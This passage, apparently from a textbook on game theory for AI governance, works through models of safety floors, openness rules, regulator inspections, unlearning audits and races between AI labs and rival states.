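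That extra income lets the developer exploit the specialist further. With safety alone, the developer has to start contributing once the specialist's floor passes 0.50, or the specialist will leave. With performance included, the developer can leave all of the safety work to the specialist until the floor passes 0.75. Safety doesn't fall at floors above 0.50.

Dividing the revenue differently doesn't always prevent these problems. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 games in which they varied both the split and the floors, then selected the splits that maximised the sum of the two payoffs, their product, or the smaller of the two. Some floors backfired under all three bargaining rules. A revenue split can encourage a firm to work harder, but it can't require the specialist to reach a particular level of safety.

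### Weaknesses of the argument

Safety in this game is a single number, so a unit of work by the specialist can replace a unit by the developer. But Laufer's Fast Company essay points out that a specialist can't easily find faults inherited from the general-purpose model. If the specialist can't repair them, the real loss of safety could be larger than the game predicts, because the product might meet its floor on tests that miss those faults. However, a developer whose neglect made compliance impossible would lose the specialist's business, so it would have a reason to do more. The game also assumes that adapting a model never makes it less safe, although the paper cites evidence that it sometimes does.

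The regulator has no payoffs and doesn't respond to anything. A regulator that understood the game would never choose 0.49. The result is therefore a warning about legislators who misjudge how much safety the market already provides, or who can pass only a weak rule after a strong one fails.

The game assumes that firms comply with their floors. If enforcement is weak, floors that would have raised safety can fail while a floor that lowers it still takes effect. Suppose that either firm can break its floor for an expected penalty of 0.01. If the developer invested nothing, the specialist would break a floor of 0.49, because stopping at 0.25 would save it almost 0.06. The developer therefore invests 0.14, just enough to make compliance worthwhile for the specialist, and safety still falls to 0.49. But floors of 0.5 and 1.0 fail. The specialist would break its floor, so the developer would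 break its own and go back to investing 0.25. Safety would stay at 0.50, and both firms would pay the penalty.

The theorem proves that safety falls, but the fall may be tiny. The largest fall in the example is a quarter, and Laufer and colleagues leave open how large the effect is in other games. They also leave open the effect of competition, which could matter more, because a specialist that could choose among several developers would be unlikely to accept a payoff of 0.0049 from one that had stopped its safety work.

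The argument also depends on customers paying for safety. If they didn't, the firms would provide none without a rule, so a floor could not reduce it. Backfiring is therefore a more serious concern for faults that customers notice, such as errors in clinical notes, than for harms to outsiders, which Allmendinger and colleagues found were mostly missing from companies' disclosures to investors.

In his essay, Laufer says that the model doesn't measure the effects of any existing law. But he thinks it is relevant to the European Union's AI Act, which puts different duties on developers of general-purpose AI and on companies that build applications. Regulators applying the game to that law would need to find out whether it requires more of developers than they already do. If it doesn't, stricter duties on applications could let developers do less.

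### Rules on openness

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two firms to study another continuous choice, how open to make a model. Some laws place lighter duties on developers of open-source AI models. The AI Act, for example, exempts them from some documentation requirements unless they make money from the model. But a model can be partly open, for instance if its developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make the model work) and keeps the training data secret.

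In this game, the developer already has a model with performance *q*₀. It chooses an openness level *ω* between 0 and 1, and pays a penalty *p* if *ω* is below a threshold *θ* set by the regulator. The specialist then improves the model to *q*₁. The payoffs are

developer: [*εω* + *δ*(1 − *ω*)]*q*₁ − *ωq*₀ − *c*(1 − *ω*)*q*₁ − *p* (the last only if *ω* < *θ*)

specialist: [1 − *δ*(1 − *ω*)]*q*₁ − (*q*₁ − *q*₀)²/*ω* − *cωq*₁

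A more open model brings the developer less revenue but some benefit to its reputation, *ε*. The developer has to document what it releases, which costs *ωq*₀. Openness makes the model cheaper for the specialist to improve, but shifts the cost of running it, *c*, from the developer to the specialist.

The specialist's payoff peaks at

*q*₁ = *q*₀ + *ω*[1 − *δ*(1 − *ω*) − *cω*]/2

Putting this into the developer's payoff gives a cubic in *ω*, which is flat at no more than two points. The developer's best choice is one of those points, full closure, full openness, or exactly *θ*. We need to check *θ* separately because the payoff jumps there as the penalty disappears.

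With *q*₀ = 0.1, *ε* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.01, firms that bargain without a rule end up with a closed model and payoffs of 0.047 and 0.049. Suppose the regulator sets *θ* at 0.5 and the developer's share *δ* is 0.8. Opening the model to the threshold is worth 0.061 to the developer, and keeping it closed is worth 0.079 minus the penalty. A penalty of 0.02 is therefore enough to make the developer comply. The specialist then raises the model's performance to about 0.25 and gets 0.104, so both firms do better than without the rule.

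The same rule would barely affect the developer of a much better model. If *q*₀ is 1, staying closed is worth 0.79 minus the penalty and complying is worth 0.011, so the penalty has to reach about 0.78 to make complying worthwhile. If the penalty is smaller, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed. If the threshold is 0.6, complying loses money, so a penalty above 0.79 drives the model off the market.

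Qiu and colleagues conclude that an openness rule's effect depends on how good the initial model is. A moderate rule can benefit both firms when the model is weak, but when the model is strong, a rule can at most transfer money from the developer to the specialist, which may still encourage the specialist to improve the model. They recommend adjusting penalties to a model's performance and running costs, so that developers of the best models can't treat the penalties as a business expense.

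They also give a formula for the penalty at which a developer is indifferent between closing its model and meeting the threshold:

*p* = *θ*[(*δ* − *ε* − *c*)*q*₁ + *q*₀]

A regulator should use the formula with care because it can overstate the penalty. It uses the same final performance *q*₁ whether or not the developer opens the model, but the specialist improves the model only if the developer opens it. For the weak model above, the formula gives a penalty of 0.136, more than seven times the 0.018 that follows from the payoffs.

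The game fits what developers do, since the most capable models tend to be closed and companies such as Google release weaker open models alongside them. Other explanations fit equally well, including fear of misuse, which the game leaves out. In the game, openness and performance are benefits, so a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities would have to add the expected harm from an open release before using the game to choose a threshold.

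## When the regulator cannot see what the developer knows

In the games solved so far, each player knew exactly where it was in the tree when it moved. Regulators seldom know this. A developer has trained its model, seen its faults and decided which ones to fix, while the regulator may have to judge the model by what the developer does with it.

### Information sets

An information set is a group of nodes that the player on move cannot tell apart. The same player moves at every node in the set and has the same actions available, because different actions would reveal which node the player had reached. A strategy assigns one action to the whole set.

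To add hidden risk to the testing-rule game, let chance choose the kind of model before the developer moves. A quarter of models are risky and have a 0.34 chance of a serious accident if nobody tests them. The rest are safe, with a chance of 0.02. The average is 0.25 × 0.34 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.10, the same as before. Testing brings either kind to 0.02. Only the developer knows which kind it has. With the rule already in force, accidents averaged and the developer's payoff first, the tree is:

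```
Chance
├─ risky model (0.25) → Developer
│  ├─ tests first                 (6.6, 4)
│  └─ releases untested → Regulator*
│     ├─ withdraws                (−2, −1)
│     └─ tolerates                (3.2, −11)
└─ safe model (0.75) → Developer
   ├─ tests first                 (6.6, 4)
   └─ releases untested → Regulator*
      ├─ withdraws                (−2, −1)
      └─ tolerates                (9.6, 5)
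```

The asterisks mark two nodes in one information set. The regulator sees an untested release but not the kind of model.

Backward induction stops at this point. The regulator would like to withdraw a risky model and tolerate a safe one, but it cannot tell them apart and has to treat them alike. To average its payoffs, it needs the probability that an untested model is risky, which depends on which developers skip the test. Backward induction has not reached the developers' choices, and those choices depend in turn on what the regulator will do, so the modeller has to solve for the developers' and the regulator's choices together.

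Subgame perfection also no longer rules out empty threats by the regulator. A subgame can't split an information set, so none starts at the regulator's response. Suppose risky models had only a 12 per cent chance of an accident. Tolerating an untested model would then be worth 0 or 5 to the regulator, and withdrawing it −1, so withdrawal would be a mistake in either case. Yet an equilibrium in which everyone tests for fear of withdrawal would still be subgame-perfect.

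### Beliefs and Bayes' rule

The remedy is to give the regulator a belief, which is a probability for each node in the information set. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs that meets two conditions. Each player's strategy must be best at every information set, given its belief there and the other players' strategies. And wherever play can arrive, the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule. If a share *a* of risky developers and a share *b* of safe ones skip the test, the rule gives

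P(risky | untested) = 0.25*a*/(0.25*a* + 0.75*b*)

For example, if half of the risky developers and all of the safe ones skip testing, an untested model is risky with probability 0.125/0.875, or about 14 per cent.

If nobody skips, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer. David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed sequential equilibrium in 1982 to deal with such cases. It requires beliefs to be the limit of those that Bayes' rule would give if players took every action with some tiny probability. In a game as short as this one, this condition excludes nothing, because it doesn't fix which kind of developer skips by mistake more often.

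Either concept removes the empty threat in the 12 per cent example, because withdrawal is not the regulator's best choice under any belief. With the original numbers, the best choice depends on *q*, the probability the regulator assigns to an untested model being risky. Tolerating the model is worth −11*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 16*q* to the regulator, and withdrawing it is worth −1, so the regulator withdraws it when *q* exceeds 0.375.

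### What skipping a test reveals

There is no fixed procedure like backward induction for finding these equilibria. In a small game, the modeller can guess how one player behaves, work out everyone else's best reply, and check whether the guessed behaviour is a best reply to theirs.

Suppose the regulator tolerates untested releases. An accident lowers the developer's payoff by 20, so a risky developer tests, because it gets 6.6 from testing and 3.2 from skipping the test. A safe developer gets 9.6 from skipping, so it skips. Skipping the test therefore signals that a model is safe, and the regulator's right response is to tolerate the release, as initially assumed.

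The accident rate is 2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent when the developer knew no more than the regulator. The regulator's expected payoff is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 5 = 4.75, more than the 4 it would get if everyone obeyed the rule. The rule contributes nothing to this, because risky developers test for fear of an accident and would do so without a rule.

Now suppose an accident reduces the developer's payoff by only 5. Testing is worth 6.9, while skipping it is worth 8.3 to a risky developer and 9.9 to a safe one if the regulator tolerates the untested release, so both kinds skip. The regulator therefore learns nothing from an untested release, and its belief stays at 0.25. Because this is below 0.375, the regulator tolerates the release, and one model in ten causes a serious accident.

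Risky developers change their behaviour where 10 − 0.34*L* = 7 − 0.02*L*, with *L* as the developer's loss from an accident, so the threshold is *L* = 3/0.32 = 9.375. The regulator can learn from a skipped test only above this threshold. Liability for accidents therefore gives risky developers a reason to test and also makes an untested release informative. *L* is probably low for the harms to outsiders that Allmendinger and colleagues found mostly missing from company filings, so a regulator should not take a developer's confidence about those harms as evidence of safety.

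### Mixed strategies

The result changes again if half of all models are risky and an accident still reduces the developer's payoff by 5. If every developer skipped testing, the regulator would believe that an untested model had a 0.5 probability of being risky and would withdraw it, so no developer would want to skip. If only safe developers skipped testing, the regulator would tolerate untested models, and risky developers would start skipping too.

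The solution is a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses among its actions at random with set probabilities. A player will do this only if those actions are equally good for it, so each side's probabilities have to make the other side indifferent between its actions.

Suppose safe developers always skip and risky ones skip with probability *a*. The regulator is indifferent when its belief is 0.375:

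0.5*a*/(0.5*a* + 0.5) = 0.375, so *a* = 0.6

If the regulator withdraws an untested model with probability *w*, a risky developer is indifferent when

8.3(1 − *w*) − 2*w* = 6.9, so *w* = 1.4/10.3 = 0.136

At that rate, a safe developer gets about 8.3 from skipping testing and 6.9 from testing, so it always skips. In equilibrium, risky developers skip testing 60 per cent of the time and the regulator withdraws about 13.6 per cent of untested releases.

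| Share of risky models | Developer's loss from an accident | Risky developers | Safe developers | Regulator's response to an untested release | Accident rate | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20 | test | skip | tolerates | 2% | 4.75 |
| 25% | 5 | skip | skip | tolerates | 10% | 1 |
| 50% | 5 | skip 60% of the time | skip | withdraws 13.6% | 10% | 0 |

The probability could describe developers' uncertainty about which official will handle the case or how busy the agency will be, so officials need not act at random. The 60 per cent could be the share of risky developers that skip, each by deliberate choice.

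In this last case, the rule raises the regulator's expected payoff from −3 to 0. Without it, the regulator couldn't withdraw any model, so every developer would skip testing. But a binding commitment to withdraw every untested model would make all developers test and give the regulator a payoff of 4.

### An equilibrium built on suspicion

All three versions of the game have another equilibrium, in which every developer tests and the regulator would withdraw any untested model on the assumption that it was risky. Because no developer skips testing, nothing contradicts this assumption. Bayes' rule doesn't rule it out, since skipping has probability zero and the rule doesn't apply to such events. Sequential equilibrium also permits it.

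When the developer loses 20 from an accident, this equilibrium is implausible. A risky developer gets 6.6 by testing and at most 3.2 by skipping the test, so it would never choose to skip. A safe developer would gain by skipping if the regulator tolerated the release. A regulator that sees an untested model should therefore conclude that it is safe. Game theorists call this argument the intuitive criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987.

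At a cost of 5, both kinds of developer would gain from skipping the test if the regulator tolerated it, so the argument excludes neither. Another approach is to assume that developers occasionally miss a test by mistake, whatever kind of model they have. The regulator's belief that an untested model is risky would then equal the overall share of risky models. If that share is a quarter, the regulator would tolerate the release and the equilibrium would not hold, but if it is half, the regulator would withdraw the model and the equilibrium would hold.

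However, a safe developer would risk releasing a model untested at a withdrawal rate of up to 25 per cent, while a risky developer would do so only up to 13.6 per cent. If an untested release is a gamble and not a mistake, it is therefore more likely to come from a safe developer. Suspicion of untested releases then looks unreasonable, even when half of all models are risky.

When a quarter of models are risky, the equilibrium in which everyone skips testing is the better prediction. When half are risky, the payoffs don't determine which equilibrium to expect, so the modeller should look at the regulator's past decisions. If the regulator withdrew the first few untested models it found, developers may well expect it to do so again. The regulator has a reason to encourage that expectation, since it gets 4 when everyone tests and 0 in the mixed equilibrium.

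### Inspections and the size of fines

In the mixed equilibrium, raising the accident cost from 5 to 8 changes only the withdrawal rate, which falls from 13.6 to 4.7 per cent. Risky developers still skip 60 per cent of the time, because that rate leaves the regulator indifferent and the regulator's payoffs haven't changed.

Until now the regulator in the testing-rule game noticed every breach. Suppose instead that it has to inspect the developer to find out whether it tested. This is an inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule while the other decides whether to inspect, and neither sees the other's choice first. *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) uses such a game to model police enforcing a speed limit. In our game, an inspection costs the regulator 1, and catching a breach is worth 5 to it. Skipping the test gains the developer 1.4,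 as in the original game, and a developer caught skipping pays a fine *F*, which is more than 1.4.

| | Regulator inspects | Regulator doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer skips the test | 1.4 − *F*, 4 | 1.4, 0 |
| Developer tests | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No cell in the payoff table is stable. If the regulator inspects, the developer tests. But if the developer tests, the regulator gains nothing by inspecting and stops, so the developer skips testing and the regulator has reason to inspect again. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed. The regulator is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the chance of a breach is 1/5, and the developer is indifferent between testing and skipping when the chance of an inspection is 1.4/*F*.

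With a fine of 7, the regulator inspects 20 per cent of the time and developers skip 20 per cent of the time. Doubling the fine to 14 halves inspections to 10 per cent, but developers still skip 20 per cent of the time. Tsebelis proves that, for any payoffs with the same ordering, a higher penalty reduces inspections and leaves the rate of breaches unchanged. Rewarding compliance has the same effect, since it too changes only the developer's payoffs. Cheaper inspections do reduce breaches. If better tools cut the regulator's cost of inspecting from 1 to 0.5, developers skip 10 per cent of the time.

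People usually expect a larger fine to deter more people because they treat the chance of an inspection as fixed. Tsebelis calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint. A lab makes the same mistake when it assumes that a regulator's past refusal rate will stay the same whatever the lab does.

The argument assumes that inspectors are free to inspect less when offenders become more careful. Replying to Tsebelis in *Further Comments on Penalty and Crime*, Tullock (1995) objected that the police answer to supervisors, so they can't simply undo what the legislature intended. The objection is strong where an agency has binding inspection targets. If the regulator in the example had to inspect slightly more than 20 per cent of developers, a fine of 7 would make all of them test, with almost the same number of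 inspections as in the mixed equilibrium. But its inspectors would then never find a violation, which would lead to proposals to cut their budget.

### The laboratory evidence

Rauhut tested the theory on 196 people in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009). Rauhut and Junker describe the design in detail in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (2009). Participants at the University of Leipzig earned money in a quiz and then spent 30 rounds as either potential thieves or inspectors. In each round, two potential thieves could steal from each other, and each had an inspector who could pay to check on them. A theft gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points, and catching a thief earned the inspector 10. The punishment was 6 points in one half of the session and 25 in the other, and some groups had the harsh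 half first.

In equilibrium, people should steal half the time under either punishment, while inspections should fall from 83 to 20 per cent when the punishment rises. But in *Crime and Punishment*, a conference talk on the experiment, Rauhut (2006) estimated that the harsher punishment cut thefts by about 21 percentage points and inspections by about 15.

The effect Tsebelis predicted appeared but was much smaller than he predicted, and deterrence, which shouldn't have happened at all, was larger. The two results are connected because inspectors under the harsh punishment checked more often than the equilibrium required, so stealing was on average worse than not stealing, and many people stopped. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are not fully rational. Rauhut also found that participants learned slowly, and 15 rounds at each level of punishment may be too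 few for inspectors to adjust. A regulator with years of data and a finance ministry asking about wasted inspections might come closer to the theory.

Modellers can most safely assume that a larger fine will reduce both breaches and inspections, and that the fall in breaches may shrink as the agency learns. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes the same pattern in experiments by several groups. It also derives Tsebelis's result for a pair of AI systems, one that solves problems and one that audits the answers. A larger penalty for the solver leads the auditor to check less often.

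### Auditing whether an AI model has forgotten

The result depends on whether the regulator keeps the fine. In Tsebelis's game, a larger fine doesn't increase the regulator's reward for catching an offender. If the regulator above kept the fines and cared only about revenue, catching a breach would be worth *F* to it, and developers would skip with probability 1/*F*. Raising the fine from 7 to 14 would then cut breaches from 14 to 7 per cent.

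Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model an auditor of this kind. European and Chinese law lets people demand that a company delete their personal data, but a model trained on the data still carries its influence. Machine unlearning removes some of that influence without retraining the model from scratch, at a cost in accuracy. The company chooses how much influence to leave behind, *ε*, where 0 means complete removal. The auditor, without seeing *ε*, chooses how many tests to run, *m*. The tests are statistical and sometimes miss a violation, so the chance of catching the company is

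1 − e^(−*mε*)

If *c* is the cost of a test and *p* is the fine, which counts as revenue for the auditor, its best number of tests is

*m* = ln(*pε*/*c*)/*ε*

as long as *pε* exceeds *c*. Otherwise it runs none. With *ε* and *c* both at 1, a fine of 10 justifies 2.3 tests on average and a fine of 20 justifies 3.0. For a given *ε*, then, a larger fine leads to more auditing, the opposite of the pattern in Tsebelis's game. For a given amount of auditing, it also makes the company delete more thoroughly, though each increase in the fine achieves less than the one before.

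The formula also implies that an auditor may test less when a company behaves worse. Once *ε* is large, a few tests expose the violation, and further ones add little. Lin and colleagues use this to explain why an auditor might cut back as deletion requests multiply. More requests make thorough unlearning more burdensome, so the company does it less thoroughly, and its failures become easier to detect. They see the same pattern in China, where audits have declined while requests have grown. A cut in the audit budget would produce the same pattern, so the example is weak support for their explanation.

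Their auditor cares about both compliance and revenue. If it keeps *m* secret, its choice can't influence the company, so it might as well maximise revenue. If it announces *m* in advance, it becomes the leader in a leader-follower game and can take deterrence into account. Lin and colleagues prove that announced auditing is more cost-effective for the regulator, and in their simulations the company gains too. European and French data protection authorities often rely on unannounced inspections. The model supports publishing how intensively they will audit. They could do this without telling a company when they will arrive.

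### What competing firms reveal

A regulator could also ask companies whether their models are safe. A risky developer can say yes as easily as a safe one, so the answer is informative only if the developer would not want to give it falsely. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) studies when this condition holds and finds that a regulator can learn less as more firms compete.

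In the model, a regulator decides whether to approve a new technology. One firm, the incumbent, dominates the existing market. If the regulator approves the technology, each firm develops its own version and the best one takes the whole market. The firms know how good every version would be, but the regulator doesn't. Each firm can recommend approval, oppose it or say nothing. The regulator wants the winning version to be good and particularly dislikes a harmful one.

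Entrants earn nothing at present, so an entrant that expects to win will recommend the technology however bad it is. The regulator can learn from this advice who would win, but not whether the product would be good. The incumbent already sells a product, so it recommends approval only if it would win with a better one. The regulator can therefore trust its recommendation to approve. But the incumbent will also oppose an excellent technology that would let another firm win.

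Suppose each firm's version has an even chance of improving on the existing product, and the regulator fears harm so much that it approves only on the incumbent's recommendation. With *n* firms, the chance of approval is (1 − 0.5^*n*)/*n*:

| Firms | Chance that the best version is an improvement | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 38% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

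With each extra firm, the technology becomes more promising but less likely to be approved. A less fearful regulator would approve by default once there were enough firms to make a good winner likely. It would then make the opposite mistake of sometimes approving a harmful product.

Callander and Li illustrate the problem with FM radio. In the 1930s the dominant American broadcaster, RCA, told the regulator that FM would interfere with existing stations and with television. Nobody could test these claims at the time, and the resulting restrictions held FM back for well over a decade.

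One proposed remedy is to give the incumbent a temporary monopoly on the new technology. If the incumbent values each year's profit at 90 per cent of the previous year's, ten years of protection are worth 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent, of the same income received permanently. The incumbent would then recommend a technology that will eventually displace it, if its own version raises its profit by at least 54 per cent during those ten years. Another remedy is to let the incumbent buy the entrant with the best version. In the model, this always brings the best product to market, but the incumbent pays nothing for the entrant, so no firm would have a reason to enter.

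Callander and Li consider AI a particularly clear case for their model, since many firms compete, few policymakers understand the technology and mistakes may be irreversible. They cite the 2023 statement by OpenAI's board that its chief executive had not been "consistently candid". The model fits AI less well than they suggest. It leaves out hard evidence, but a regulator that can run its own tests on an AI system doesn't have to rely on anyone's recommendation. It also leaves out small experiments, such as the trial releases that Guerreiro and colleagues study. It is also unclear which firm is the incumbent when the leading AI developers all sell similar products and all want approval for their next one.

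The result also depends on a choice between equilibria. With three or more firms, there is also an equilibrium in which all of them tell the truth, because the regulator can spot a single liar by comparing its answer with the others. Callander and Li set this equilibrium aside because it relies on the participation of firms that will lose either way and have no reason to lobby. They assume that such firms stay silent, which is plausible when lobbying is voluntary. If a law required every developer to answer the regulator's questions, the truthful equilibrium would be easier to believe, and more competitors would make lies easier to catch.

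### Secrecy and openness between rival states

Rivals also hide things from each other, and more openness doesn't always make them safer. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compares races in which neither of two states knows its own or the other's capabilities, each knows only its own, or each knows both.

Each state has a research capability *x* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is *x* − *s*. The better performer is more likely to win. The winner's technology works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *η* if its rival wins safely, where *η* measures enmity. The chance of winning follows the same S-shaped curve as in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. The decisiveness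 parameter *m* sets how much a small lead matters. When *m* is 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning.

If capabilities are public and the race is so decisive that the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level is Δ/*η*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability and *η* is the level of enmity. With enmity at 0.9, a lead of 0.9 or more lets the leader be completely safe. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent with a lead of 0.45 and 90 per cent with a lead of 0.09. Making capabilities public makes a race less dangerous when the states are unequal, but more dangerous when they are close rivals.

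When each state knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak states. A state that knows it is weak assumes it is probably behind and cuts corners to catch up, even if its rival is just as weak. Whether public or private knowledge is more dangerous depends on decisiveness. In the main numerical example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge is safer until *m* reaches about 6 and more dangerous above that. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge, because a state that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would help.

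Cases from the Cold War illustrate the argument. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted, without offering proof, that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was far behind and built missiles rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and it set off the Space Race. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a similar race. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, and each has other explanations. South Africa's neighbours, for instance, had little capacity to join a nuclear race.

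Emery-Xu and colleagues expect openness to help in the early stages of a technology, when nobody knows which efforts will succeed, and to become dangerous near the end. In 2023 they classed advanced AI as early-stage, citing experts who thought human-level systems were decades away. AI has since advanced much faster, so a modeller should now try high values of *m* as well as low ones before recommending that rivals reveal what they can do. The model also treats information as fixed, although states can choose to publish, bluff or spy, and it reduces the race to a single choice of safety level, so no one can react to a rival's hidden progress during the race.

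## Modelling races that last many rounds

When labs compete for years, each can watch the other and change course, but a tree that shows every such change soon becomes too large to draw. Suppose two labs choose once a year, simultaneously, between racing and pacing. Each year has four possible results, so after ten years there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible histories. Each lab has 349,525 points at which it might have to choose, and a strategy must specify a choice at every one. Backward induction works back from the last move, so it can't start if the race doesn't have one.

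### Known and unknown endings

Suppose each lab gets a payoff of 2 a year when both pace and 1 when both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. In any single year, each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does, just as each prisoner does better by confessing in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

If both labs know that the race ends after ten years, we can solve the game by backward induction without drawing the tree. Neither lab can reward or punish the other after the tenth year, so both race in that year. In the ninth year, both know that they will race in the tenth whatever happens, so restraint would bring no later reward and they race then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Game theorists call this unravelling. Each lab ends up with 10 instead of the 20 it would get if both paced throughout.

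The result changes if the labs don't know which year will be the last. Suppose that after each year the race continues with probability *p*, and each lab follows a grim trigger, which means it paces until somebody races and then races for ever. Pacing is worth 2/(1 − *p*) to each lab. A lab that races now gets 3 this year and 1 in each later year, which is worth 3 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Pacing is at least as good when *p* is ½ or more, so the labs can cooperate if they expect the race to last at least two years on average. They may still fail to cooperate, because racing every year is also an equilibrium.

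Cooperation can last only if the players don't know a date by which the race will end. If everyone knew that it would be over by 2040, cooperation would unravel backwards from 2040. For the same reason, a pacing agreement with a fixed expiry date is weaker than one that continues until somebody gives notice.

Unravelling also requires that racing be the only equilibrium of a single round. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, both states pausing and both states racing are equilibria when the harm from a catastrophe is in a middle range. If two states played that game ten times, both pausing in every round would be an equilibrium even if they knew which round was the last.

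### From histories to states

A modeller can make a long race manageable by replacing its history with a state, a short list of the facts that still affect future payoffs. Suppose racing moves a lab's capability forward by two steps a year and pacing moves it by one. If future payoffs depend only on the year and the two labs' capabilities, the order in which each lab raced and paced doesn't matter. The ten-year race then has 385 states in which the labs choose, instead of 349,525 histories.

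A Markov strategy gives an action for each state. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a set of Markov strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own, whatever state the game has reached. It is a kind of subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Restricting players to Markov strategies prevents them from punishing past actions that don't affect the current state. This rules out the grim trigger in the repeated game above, where past racing has no effect on later payoffs. In a technology race, however, a lab that breaks an agreement usually gains a lead. The lead is part of the state, so the lab's rival can respond to it.

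### Racing and pacing in continuous time

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, uses this method for two firms that can change speed at any moment. Each chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability *A* is the sum of its past progress, and the capability frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

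There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster occurs at a hazard rate *λ*, which may rise as the gap grows. With a constant hazard of 0.05 a year, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−0.05*t*). A pause doesn't end the danger at once, because the risk comes from capabilities that already exist and lasts until safety catches up.

Until a disaster, firm *i* earns profit at the rate

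e^(*αA*ᵢ − *βA*ⱼ)

where *α* measures how much its own progress raises its profit and *β* how much its rival's progress lowers it. *α* is larger than *β*, so equal progress makes both firms richer. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. The firms care about no other harm, and they discount future profits at a rate *r*.

If the firms are level at the safety threshold and the hazard is constant, the two simplest joint plans are worth the following multiples of a firm's current annual profit:

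both pace for ever: 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

both race for ever: 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

With a discount rate of 0.10, net profit growth (*α* − *β*) of 0.06 and a safety speed of 0.5, joint pacing is worth 1/0.07, or 14.3. Joint racing is worth 20 at a hazard of 0.01 and 11.1 at a hazard of 0.05. The two have equal value at a hazard of 0.03.

This is only a comparison of payoffs. It shows which plan the firms would prefer if they could choose together, while an equilibrium depends on what each would do alone. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for that:

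- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing isn't.
- If it is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times isn't.

With a constant hazard, the lower cutoff is 0.03, the hazard at which the payoffs are equal. The upper cutoff depends on *α* alone. If *α* is 0.12 and *β* is 0.06, the upper cutoff is 0.06. At a hazard of 0.05, the firms might race although both would be better off pacing.

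The lower cutoff exists because a firm that starts level with its rival and always races sets the frontier. It faces the same danger as in a joint race, and its rival can't get ahead of it, so it earns at least the joint-racing payoff whatever the rival does. If that payoff is higher than the payoff from pacing, no promise or threat can keep the firm pacing.

The upper cutoff comes from the choice of a firm that is ahead. Suppose the leader is at the safety threshold with a lead of half a year's work at full speed. It can race on and keep its lead, or slow to half speed, which removes the danger for the year its rival needs to catch up. The value of slowing depends on what both firms do afterwards:

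| Hazard | Leader races on | Leader slows, then both pace | Leader slows, then both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20.0 | 13.9 | 19.0 | racing |
| 0.05 | 11.1 | 13.9 | 11.0 | racing and pacing |
| 0.07 | 9.1 | 13.9 | 9.2 | pacing |

At 0.05 the leader slows only if it expects its rival to pace after catching up. At 0.07 the leader slows even against a rival that will never pace, because a temporary escape from danger is worth the lost lead. If a firm that is level with its rival slowed, the rival would take over the frontier and the danger would stay the same.

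If the hazard rises with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value. Their result for high hazards rules out racing in every state as an equilibrium. It doesn't rule out all other equilibria that involve some racing, so it doesn't show that firms will pace.

### Late starts and faster safety research

The pacing equilibrium doesn't make firms pace from every starting point. If they are level but already above the threshold, pacing requires them to pause until safety catches up, while the danger continues and their profits don't grow. At a hazard of 0.05, the example's firms would accept a pause of up to about 3.6 years, but would race on if safety needed longer. Appeals to pace can therefore fail even when firms would have followed them earlier.

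Faster safety research can stop racing from being an equilibrium, because it leaves a firm with little extra growth to gain from racing over pacing. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the cutoffs to 0.015 and 0.03, so racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.05. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost full speed, because the frontier stays close to the threshold and a race carries little risk.

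### Strategies that use the whole history

Fudenberg and Koh also allow strategies that depend on everything that has happened. Below the upper cutoff, a grim trigger can sustain pacing whenever both firms do at least as well when both pace as when both race. The threat to start a dangerous race is credible because racing is an equilibrium in that range.

Strategies with memory can also earn firms more than permanent pacing would. If *r* + *λ* is below *α* and the hazard is between the cutoffs, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing beyond the safety threshold. The firms' best equilibrium is therefore not always safe, which matters if a government lets them negotiate the terms of pacing themselves.

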